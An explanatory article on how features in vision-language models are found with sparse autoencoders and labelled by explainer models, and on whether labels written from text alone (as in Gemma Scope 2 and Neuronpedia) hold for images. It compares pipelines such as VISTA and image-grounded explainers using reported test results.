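# Labelling the features of vision-language models with explainers that cannot see images

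## How features in a vision-language model are found and labelled

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input, such as a photograph of a dog and the question "What breed is this?", and replies in text. Interpretability research tries to work out how such a model gets from input to reply. One common method splits the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something different in the input. There can be hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to go through by hand. Researchers therefore have a second AI model, the explainer, write a short label for each one, such as "dogs" or "questions about animals". Researchers and auditors then work mostly from these labels.

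An explainer can read the same kind of input as a text-only model, but it may not be able to see the images that a vision-language model processes. In one of the largest public collections of labelled features, several of the models accept images, but the explainer read only text. How much this matters depends on where the features come from and what the labels are based on.

### From a photograph to a feature

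A vision encoder first divides the photograph into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, count 24 by 24 patches, or 576 per image, in LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model. A projector, usually a small network, then converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, the model families used in much of this research, both have a projector. Some other models have no projector of this kind. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, mention designs with cross-attention, in which layers of the language model receive information from the image vectors through separate connections.

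The projector outputs a series of visual tokens, one per patch. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) notes that in LLaVA these and the text tokens (words or pieces of words) form one sequence. The language model passes this sequence through its layers. Each layer moves information between positions and adds its result to a running vector at every position, which researchers call the residual stream. Halfway through the model, the patch that shows the dog's ear has one such vector, and the word "breed" has another of the same length. By then both vectors contain information from other positions, so the patch vector no longer describes only the patch.

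Since the two vectors have the same length, one tool can read both. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild these vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

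Here $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers taken from the model. The encoder turns it into $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$ and nearly all the entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each of the few directions with nonzero entries by its entry in $f(x)$ and adds the results. The sum $\hat{x}$ should be close to $x$.

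The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In a "JumpReLU" SAE, the type that McDougall and colleagues use, every feature has its own learned threshold: a value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. Lanza and colleagues use a "Top-K" SAE, which keeps the $K$ largest values and drops the rest (256 out of 131,072 in their case). For the JumpReLU type, training makes the following loss as small as possible:

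$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the vector. The second counts the nonzero entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer of them. The loss does not measure meaning. A feature is a direction that helped rebuild the vectors in the training data, and it has to be checked empirically whether that direction matches anything people have a word for.

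Feature $i$ is active on a patch or a word when its entry $f_i(x)$ is greater than zero. For example, a feature for dogs might be active on forty patches of the photograph and on the word "breed". Liao and colleagues apply this rule to both patches and text tokens, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applies it to text in a test of labels across languages.

Ranking whole images also requires a rule for combining a feature's activity across patches. Lanza and colleagues average the activity over all 576 patches, which favours images where the feature covers much of the picture over images where it is strong on one small object. Liao and colleagues multiply the mean activity by a measure of how well the active patches overlap with a single coherent region, so images with scattered activity rank lower. The two rules can give an explainer different images for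 the same feature.

### Writing and scoring the labels

Automated labelling began with text models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given text on which the neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity. OpenAI published the work and released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Slightly more than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said the vast majority scored poorly.

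Neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. SAE features tend to be less likely to mix unrelated things, and current pipelines mostly label those. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that others have since adopted, and its steps are typical.

Labelling begins by running a large body of text through the subject model (the model whose features need labels) and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. The choice of text affects how many features are ever active. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active on the sample, compared with only 1% on data closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that responds mainly to pictures would presumably appear inactive, or nearly so, on a text-only sample.

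Next, the pipeline selects examples for each feature and shows them to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strength written alongside. They put the cost at about \$200 per million features. Many pipelines show only the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that the resulting labels are often concise and specific, and describe those examples well, but miss the rest of what the feature does. Sampling evenly across all levels of activity can make the labels too broad to mean much.

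The last step is to score the label. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which a scorer reads the label and predicts how active the feature is on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity. Paulo and colleagues use easier tests. In "detection", the scorer reads the label and a set of snippets and picks out those on which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that these tests take about 4 seconds, compared with 74 for simulation. Their results correlate only moderately with simulation scores, at 0.61, so the faster tests do not measure quite the same thing as simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost \$1,300, against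 about \$200,000 with earlier methods.

Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their labels, offers scoring of this kind and gives the formula:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of snippets on which the feature is active, and $TP$ is the number of those that the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of snippets on which the feature is inactive, and $TN$ is the number of those that the scorer rejects. The standard setting uses 100 snippets of each kind. If a label leads the scorer to accept 90 of the active snippets and reject 80 of the inactive ones, it scores 0.85. A label so vague that the scorer accepts every snippet scores 0.5.

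Newer pipelines add to this design. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to group a neuron's examples by concept, and it writes and scores an explanation for each group. Paulo and colleagues also describe features that are easier to recognise by their effect on the model's output than by their input, such as one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They score the labels of such features by intervening on the features and checking whether the labels fit the resulting text.

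All of these methods share a limit that OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. An explanation describes a correlation found in a particular dataset, so even one with a high score may fail on very different text. Photographs differ from web text even more, so a label written from web text may also fail on them.

### Where images can drop out

In a vision-language model, the same procedure can leave images out of the SAE's training data, the explainer's examples, or the scorer's examples. Each of these choices is independent of the others.

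The SAE's training data determines which directions get into the dictionary. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs for LLaVA-NeXT trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with image and text tokens shuffled together. Liao and colleagues also train on both. An SAE trained only on text vectors will still run on visual tokens, because the format is the same, and some of its features may well be active on them. *Line of Sight* cites a known case in Anthropic's model Claude, where a text-only SAE had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responds to images. But training on text does not push the SAE to learn a direction for something people seldom write about, such as a particular type of surface texture. If that direction is missing from the dictionary, even an explainer that can see images cannot label it.

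Researchers then choose what to show the explainer. Lanza and colleagues use an image-grounded explainer, a larger vision-language model. They take the five images on which a feature is most active on average, black out every patch where it is inactive, and give the explainer the results along with each image's question and answer. A text-only explainer receives text snippets like those of Paulo and colleagues, so if a feature is active on both dog pictures and the word "breed", the evidence includes the word but not the pictures.

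There is an arrangement in between, which is easy to confuse with text-only labelling because a text model writes the final label. Liao and colleagues first have a vision-language model describe the active region of each image in words. A language model then reads the descriptions and summarises what they have in common. This second model never receives a pixel, but information about the image does reach it, filtered through another model's description. A text-only explainer in the strict sense gets no trace of the image at all. (Liao and colleagues also use captions in another way: they caption whole images, run the captions through the subject model as ordinary text, and look at which words activate the feature. A caption of that sort is simply more text, and it may describe parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the feature.)

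The examples used for scoring determine which mistakes a score can reveal. Lanza and colleagues score image labels with CLIP and ALIGN, two models that place pictures and phrases in a shared space and so can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. They score text labels with detection and fuzzing. If a pipeline scores labels on text alone, the label "dogs" can score very well whether the feature is active on pictures of dogs, pictures of lawns or no pictures at all.

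### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 is a real case in which neither the training data nor the explainer's examples contain images. It is an open collection of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the three largest (4, 12 and 27 billion) take images. In its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement, Google DeepMind calls the collection the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date, and hopes researchers will use it to audit and debug AI agents and to work on problems such as jailbreaks.

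McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs on Gemma 3's activations on text from the same distribution as its text pretraining data. For the instruction-tuned models, which people chat with, they continued training those SAEs on conversations. The user prompts came from two open collections of text chats, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the replies. So neither set of SAEs was trained on visual tokens. McDougall and colleagues also ran an automated check of interpretability, in which one model explains a feature from text sequences and then sorts further sequences by whether the feature is active. They report the results for the 1-billion-parameter model, which cannot take images.

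The labels that most users see come from Neuronpedia. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card refers users to the site to get a sense of the features, and the site generates the labels itself, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* page. Its method is adapted from that of Bills and colleagues, and Lin (2025) explains the changes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The explainer now also gets the words that the feature most strongly promotes in the model's output (the "top positive logits") and is told to keep the label short. In Lin's example, the old method described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The promoted words were all cities, and the new label was "cities". Lin expects that the method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts, because the explainer often works from lists of tokens without their full context.

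According to Neuronpedia, the explainer in its current default method receives 24 tokens of text around the point where the feature is most active, the most activating token, and the top 10 promoted words. The explainer is usually Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model. For one feature of the 27-billion-parameter model, the same page mistakenly stores the explainer's entire working in place of the label. This working confirms the list of inputs, since it covers tokens, the tokens that follow them, promoted words and short texts, but no picture or description of one. Neuronpedia has since added SAEs for the newer Gemma 4 models, released in June 2026, and the explainer's working there shows the same lists of tokens.

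One feature in the 27-billion-parameter model is labelled "images and photos". According to the feature's page, the data behind the label is 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from the two chat collections. The label therefore reflects text, presumably text that mentions images and photos, and the page doesn't show whether the feature is active when the model looks at an actual photo. The promoted words could in principle help, since they depend on the feature's direction and need no examples. A feature for dog pictures, for instance, might promote the word "dog". But the words promoted by this feature include "3", "4" and the French word "espèce", which are little evidence of whether it responds to photos.

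Labels often have no scores. A feature of the 4-billion-parameter model has the label "blog post Review" and the note "No Scores". It is active on 19.5% of tokens, but it is unlikely that a fifth of the text in ordinary chats is about reviewing blog posts. Another feature has four unscored labels from different methods and explainers: "oakland", "Oak", "words starting with O", and a longer one about proper nouns and place names. The labels are therefore provisional even as descriptions of text, and any gap in how they cover images is an additional problem.

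The choices in the three pipelines for vision-language models compare as follows.

| Pipeline | SAE training data | What the explainer sees | How the labels are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 with Neuronpedia labels | Text | Text snippets and promoted words | On text, where there is a score |
| Lanza and colleagues | Images and text | Masked images with question and answer; marked text with its image | CLIP and ALIGN for images; detection and fuzzing for text |
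| Liao and colleagues | Images and text | Descriptions of image regions; marked text | A language model compares the image and text summaries |

### Three views on labelling

Researchers disagree about how to handle features that may respond to images. One view is that labels from text carry over. If the language model processes visual tokens much as it processes words, a feature that means "dog" in a sentence should also mean "dog" in a photograph and would not need a new label. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and adapt the model to the existing labels by training the projector to map visual tokens into the space of an SAE already labelled from text.

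On a second view, the explainer must be given the images, because finding out what a feature does on images requires looking at them. Lanza and colleagues give the explainer the images themselves, while Liao and colleagues give it descriptions of the images.

A third group of methods labels a feature from a model's own response to it, without using examples. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image and add a feature's direction to the activations in its vision encoder, a technique known as steering. They then ask the model what it "sees" and use its answer as the label.

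## The case that labels written from text also hold for images

One reason to expect text labels to carry over to images is the way developers usually build vision-language models. They first train a language model on text, which gives it internal directions for dogs, bridges and most other things people write about. They then add a vision encoder and a projector. The language model's layers respond to directions they learned from text, so a projector that mapped dog pictures to unrelated directions would be of little use. Training should therefore teach the projector to map dog pictures towards the direction for "dog". If that direction is a feature that an explainer has labelled "dogs" from text, the label should also be correct for the pictures.

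The argument is strongest when the language model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the projector trains. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentLens* that the projector can be as simple as a linear map and still give a working model. A linear map can rotate and stretch vectors, but it can't do any reasoning. Nearly all the processing that turns the picture into an answer must then happen in the vision encoder or in layers that learned only from text.

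A label written from text holds for images only if pictures activate the same direction as the matching words. The label must also describe what the direction stands for in general, including uses that never appeared in the explainer's text. Most of the research tests only whether pictures and words share directions.

### Features in Claude that respond to pictures

The best-known early evidence came from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. The SAEs' training data contained no images, yet some features were active on pictures of the same things they responded to in text. These included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

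Templeton and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign for safety, though they called the observation very preliminary and warned against inferring too much from it. Anyone who relies on interpretability to judge a model needs the analysis to hold on inputs unlike those it was based on, and images are very unlike text.

Scaling Monosemanticity shows that a feature learned from text can respond to pictures of the same thing, but not how many of the 34 million features do. The four features it tests on specificity were selected because they were easy to interpret. For each, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations against the proposed description, but those activations came from text. The paper's text examples came from large public datasets and included random samples at different levels of activity, while its image examples were picked by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. It is therefore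 unclear what else the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to in pictures. In text, it is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

### Pictures in a frozen language model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested the argument directly by connecting CLIP's vision encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with a linear projector. They froze both models and trained only the projector, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the combined model got 39.6% right, compared with 62% for the larger LLaVA-1.5, whose language model also trains on images. The combined model was weaker, but its frozen language model was still able to use the pictures.

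Since Gemma itself had not changed, Venhoff and colleagues could apply SAEs that Google had already trained on its text activations (the original Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2). For each layer $l$, they measured how well the SAE rebuilt the visual tokens:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert v_l^i - \text{SAE}_l(v_l^i)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $v_l^i$ is the vector of visual token $i$ at that layer, $\text{SAE}_l(v_l^i)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $N$ is the number of visual tokens (256 per image). A low error means directions learned from text can rebuild the visual token. They also measured the fraction of the dictionary that was active. If images are represented with text features, a visual token should activate only a few of them, as a word does. Over 5,000 examples, both measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens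 fitted the text dictionary poorly.

In the next test, they took the three most active features at every layer for each of 1,000 images, looked up the labels written from text, and asked GPT-4o whether any of those labels strongly matched something in the image. The match rate rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and also converged around layer 18. They plot the rates but don't give the numbers.

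The test is easy to pass because only one of three labels has to fit, and an ordinary photograph contains many things that a label could match. Venhoff and colleagues compared the results with text versions of the same examples but not with labels paired with the wrong image, so there is no estimate of how many matches were due to chance. They also left out features active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text used to produce the labels, because such features are often uninterpretable. That makes sense when looking for image content, but the text label of a feature active on a large share of images could be badly misleading.

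A study by Krojer and colleagues may offer a fairly simple explanation for the poor fit in early layers. They compared visual tokens directly with text, without using SAEs. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the vectors of words in context at eight layers. For each visual token, they looked up the five closest stored vectors. A patch showing part of a clock tower, for example, might return the word "clocks" from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five words fitted the patch or something else in the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting word. The figures were 32% and 24% for two older methods, which compare visual tokens with the model's input or output vocabulary instead of words in context.

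The visual tokens in the first few layers tended to be closest to text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. But an SAE for layer 2 learns its dictionary from text at layer 2. If visual tokens at layer 2 resemble text at layer 8, that SAE will fit them badly even though the language model has text representations for them. The labels would then fail in early layers because the dictionary came from the wrong layer. Reading early visual tokens with an SAE from a middle layer would test this explanation.

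Six of the 15 models were ordinary released models that nobody had altered for the study, which makes this the best evidence for shared representations in such models. The share of visual tokens with a fitting word ranged from 86% in Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low results to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they corrected for this, the three worst-affected models stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. But finding a fitting word for a visual token is different from labelling a feature. Image captions also contain many words for visible things, which labels written from web text or chats may lack. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches affect the models' answers.

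Steering experiments give some evidence that directions found in text can affect how existing vision-language models answer questions about images. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, derived directions from the text-only language models inside several vision-language models and used them to steer the full models on visual tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 7.3% on spatial relationships and up to 3.3% on counting. These gains came from mean shift, a method that does not need an SAE. Better answers also don't establish that any particular label fits a picture, since a direction could help by changing how the model handles the question.

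### Text labels on ordinary pictures

Another way to test the argument is to check whether a word and a picture of the same thing activate the same features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports this comparison for LLaVA 1.5. The model first answered a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image, then described a picture of a clock from a prompt that didn't name the object. For nearly all the classes examined, the most active features in the two cases overlapped heavily.

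However, the features for the picture came from the model's written response. By that point the model may simply be writing about a clock, so the overlap could appear even if the image patches had activated quite different features. The SAE was also trained on LLaVA's activations during image captioning, so the result provides little evidence about SAEs trained on text. The paper calls the finding a qualitative observation that needs validation.

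Chen, Gallifant and colleagues list the labels in an Alignment Forum post that they describe as work in progress. They applied an SAE trained on the text activations of Gemma-2B to a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B. They used 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, and removed features that turned up more than 1,000 times. For each class, the table below gives the label of the feature that appeared in the most pictures, with the number of pictures out of 100.

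| Pictures of | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | A book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscrapers | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
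| Boys | Sports teams and community organizations (17) | Interior design (52) | Cultural or traditional clothing (87) | Clothing and apparel products (89) |
| Clouds | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather conditions (24) | Aerial activities and operations (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, most labels are unrelated to the pictures. By layer 10, the labels for dolphins and skyscrapers are about right. Venhoff and colleagues found the same trend, and it appears here even though training on images had changed LLaVA's language model.

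Some labels are still wrong in the deeper layers. At layer 10, a feature labelled as skin ageing was active on 59 of the 100 cloud pictures, and one labelled as character names and storytelling was active on 62 of the skyscraper pictures. At layer 12, the second most common feature for clouds, active on 89 of the cloud pictures, was labelled as cloud computing.

The cloud computing feature does seem to be shared between text and images. It presumably responds to the word "cloud", and the explainer's examples presumably came mostly from writing about computers. The label could describe those examples fairly and still be wrong about the pictures, and someone searching the labels for features that respond to the sky would miss it. A feature can therefore carry over from text to images even when its label doesn't. Four classes are too few to tell how common this is. Finding out would require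 comparing each feature's text and images across a whole dictionary.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to classify pictures from their features. They report that it performed nearly as well as LLaVA's vision encoder, which scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports promising but preliminary results of the same kind for PaliGemma 2, another vision-language model. Results like these show that text-trained features keep a lot of information about images, but not that the labels are right, because a classifier can recognise clouds from any feature that is regularly active on them, even one labelled "cloud computing".

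### VISTA: training the projector to fit the text features

Kravets and colleagues' method, VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), trains the projector so that images line up with text features from the start, rather than only in the later layers. The main motivation is to avoid the extra training and new labels needed to adapt existing SAEs to images. They put the compute used for Gemma Scope at about 20% of GPT-3's total, and estimate that relabelling the features of Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to an explainer, or roughly one for each feature across the model's 26 layers.

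At the prices Paulo and colleagues and EleutherAI gave for labelling from text, half a million requests would cost only about \$100 to \$430. Requests with images would cost more, but avoiding the SAE training probably saves more than avoiding images does. VISTA takes 200 to 290 GPU hours, including the time to train the projector, which the model needs anyway.

The set-up follows that of Venhoff and colleagues, with a frozen vision encoder, a frozen language model and a linear projector. Normally the projector trains only on the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, which measures how well the model predicts the correct caption or answer. VISTA adds a second loss:

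$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\left\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e_v^l) - e_v^l \right\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$$

Here $e_v^l$ stands for the visual tokens at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the loss applies (the first five in the main experiments). The added term is the reconstruction error that Venhoff and colleagues measured, averaged over those layers, so a low error there after training is expected and proves little. But the loss contains no labels, so training on it doesn't directly teach the projector to match dog pictures with the feature labelled "dogs", and checking the labels afterwards is still a real test.

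For that test, Kravets and colleagues again took the three most active features at each layer and had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compare the features' Neuronpedia labels with the image. Their main set-up paired the language model Gemma-2-2B with the vision encoder DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The added loss raised the match rate about threefold on average. They report a rate of 0.63 with VISTA, and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs. If the threefold rise refers to the same average, the rate without VISTA was about 0.2.

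A feature's label can correctly name something in an image even if the feature is most active on a different part of it. Kravets and colleagues took labels that named an object in a photograph and tested whether the patch with the strongest activity was on that object. With Gemma-2-2B, it was on the object in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another encoder that trains without captions) and only 20.1% for CLIP. They suggest that this is because CLIP learns to match whole images with captions, which requires little information about where things are. Since the LLaVA models use CLIP, the feature for "cat" in one of them might be most active on a patch that shows the sofa. The result also depends on the language model, as CLIP's score rose to 64.2% with the larger Gemma-2-9B.

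Kravets and colleagues then tested the labels by steering. To remove a cat from the model's description, they subtracted the direction of the "cat" feature from the visual tokens covering the cat. To replace it with a dog, they added the "dog" direction to the same tokens. They did this on 100 photographs with various objects, and a judge model scored each new description. It gave 2 points if the object changed and the rest stayed accurate, 1 point if the object changed but the description included invented details, and 0 if the steering failed. They compared their method with VisionSAE and PatchSAE, two earlier methods that steer the CLIP encoder with SAEs trained on images. The average scores were as follows.

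| Method | Vision encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same steering without the added loss | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same steering without the added loss | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE, whole image | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

With DINOv2, VISTA beat the best earlier method by 35% on removal and 47% on replacement. With CLIP, however, it scored well below both earlier methods and slightly below the same steering without the added loss. Even with DINOv2, the model often describes something else in place of what was removed. After the cat on a couch was removed, for example, it described a person sitting there. Abstract directions also worked in some examples. With a "danger" direction added to the patches showing a dog, the model replied that the dog was not safe to approach.

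The added loss can also change how well the model answers questions. These are the percentages of correct answers on GQA, first without the loss and then with it.

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.0 → 41.0 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 40.5 → 39.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 44.9 → 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3 → 44.5 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

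The Gemma models lost between 0.2 and 5.5 points, while LLaMA gained with every encoder. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On POPE, which tests whether a model can identify which objects are in a picture, Gemma-2-2B with CLIP recognised 62.4% of the objects that were present, down from 74.5%. With DINOv2, this figure rose from 61.5% to 70.6%. Kravets and colleagues applied the loss to five layers because this kept performance closest to the original model's, of the options they tried.

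### Whether VISTA explains an existing model

The threefold rise also shows how badly text labels fit before VISTA. The match rate was about 0.2, so in roughly four out of five cases none of the three strongest features had a label that matched anything in the picture. In the Gemma models, labels fit better than this average in the later layers, but LLaMA-3.1-8B showed no such improvement. Without the added loss, its visual tokens had a high reconstruction error and activated too many features throughout the layers, and the match rate stayed low. The late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found in Gemma therefore can't be assumed in other models.

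This is surprising, because Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for most visual tokens at every layer in models built on the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. The two teams trained their projectors differently, which may explain some of the contrast. Their tests also measure different things. Krojer and colleagues look for the closest text vector, even if it is some distance away. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole visual token, and any part that resembles no text can raise the error and activate unrelated features. LLaMA's visual tokens may therefore be close to the right words even when a text-trained SAE gives them the wrong labels.

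VISTA avoids the problem by changing the model. Its new projector changes every visual token that enters the language model, so labels that fit afterwards describe the retrained version. The difference can be large, as when LLaMA with DINOv2 went from 41% to nearly 52% on GQA. An auditor studying a model already in use would instead learn about a similar model, which may handle images differently. This isn't a problem for a developer who includes the loss from the start and releases that model.

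The steering experiment is the best reply from Kravets and colleagues. They argue that it rules out the possibility that the alignment is "merely an artifact of the matching rate metric". Adding the "dog" direction to a few patches turned the cat into a dog and left the couch and pillow in place, which should not happen if the visual tokens did not use the text features. They also kept the language model, the SAEs and the labels unchanged, so the better fit does not come from rewriting the labels to suit the pictures.

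This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful in the retrained model. The same experiment suggests that they don't hold in the original model, since steering without the added loss almost always failed with DINOv2. But that comparison may be too harsh, because the steering took place in the first three layers of Gemma, where an unaltered model's visual tokens don't yet match the text features. Steering around layer 18 would be a fairer test of whether text labels hold without retraining.

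Any gaps in the text SAE's dictionary also affect VISTA. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare visual concepts may activate broader, less precise features. The added loss could make this worse, because it penalises any part of a visual token that text features can't reconstruct.

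## The case for giving the explainer the images, directly or as descriptions

The explainer that produced the "cloud computing" label would probably have mentioned clouds if it had also been given the 89 cloud pictures that activated the feature. The case for an image-grounded explainer starts from mistakes like this one. A more capable text-only explainer would not fix them, because the necessary information is missing from its input.

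The argument holds even if pictures and words share most features, because a label written from text alone is only a prediction about pictures.

Images are harder to use as evidence than text. A photograph contains many things, and the explainer has to work out which of them the feature responds to. The label therefore depends on which images the explainer gets, how much of each one it can see, and whether it sees the images or reads another model's descriptions of them.

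### Labels from the five most active images

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) say they built the first pipeline that labels a vision-language model's features automatically from images. The explainer, LLaVA-OV-72B, was related to the subject model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and nine times as large.

They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of the subject model, using about 779,000 examples from the model's fine-tuning data. They then ran 46,684 images through the model and recorded each feature's activity on the 576 patches of every image. For each feature, they took the five images with the highest average activity and blacked out everything except the most active patches. The explainer received the five masked images and was told to describe what the visible regions had in common. If it saw no pattern,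 or only a few scattered spots, it had to reply that it could not produce a description.

To score a label, a small language model first shortens it, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks" to "Train tracks". Two vision models, Grounding DINO and SAM, then find and outline everything in the image that fits the phrase. The score is the overlap between the outlined region $S$ and the region $A$ where the feature is active, known as intersection over union (IoU):

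$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

An IoU of 1 means the two regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. A feature labelled as railway tracks scored 0.69. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well the label fits the images. Finally, GPT-4o judged whether 600 labels were consistent with the active regions, and two human experts did the same for each of 60 labels.

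The table shows the results for a subset of 5,000 features, grouped by what the label describes. The numbers in brackets are the scores when random images replace the feature's own.

| Label describes | IoU | CLIP score | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 (0.007) | 24.4 (18.1) | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 (0.005) | 24.0 (18.2) | 84% | 85% |
| Part of an object | 0.21 (0.007) | 23.5 (18.1) | 90% | 60% |
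| Material | 0.39 (0.01) | 24.1 (18.1) | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 (0.007) | 20.9 (18.4) | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 (0.005) | 20.3 (19.6) | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 (0.005) | 23.6 (18.2) | 89% | 75% |

The labels are far better than chance, so the explainer learned something about the features from the images. An average overlap of 0.20 is low, but the measure is strict. A feature for street lamps and signs scored only 0.17, and one for written words 0.10, although Zhang and colleagues considered both labels accurate. The human reviews are probably a better guide, and they suggest that about one label in four was wrong.

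Colour labels did worst. Their CLIP scores were barely above those for random images, and people accepted only 60% of them, while GPT-4o accepted 92%. A text-only explainer is likely to have trouble with colours and textures too, so images ought to help most with these properties. The human sample is small, but the gap between the two acceptance rates suggests that an AI judge can accept too many labels for them.

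Zhang and colleagues also computed the IoU and CLIP scores on the same five images the explainer had seen, so a label that fits those images and little else would still score well.

### What steering adds to an image label

Zhang and colleagues then steered the subject model by fixing a feature's activity at a high value. One feature was active on pictures of people eating. When they raised it and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model generated one about a greedy man. When they raised a feature for happiness, the model generated a statement that it felt happy instead of its usual reply that it was just an AI and had no feelings.

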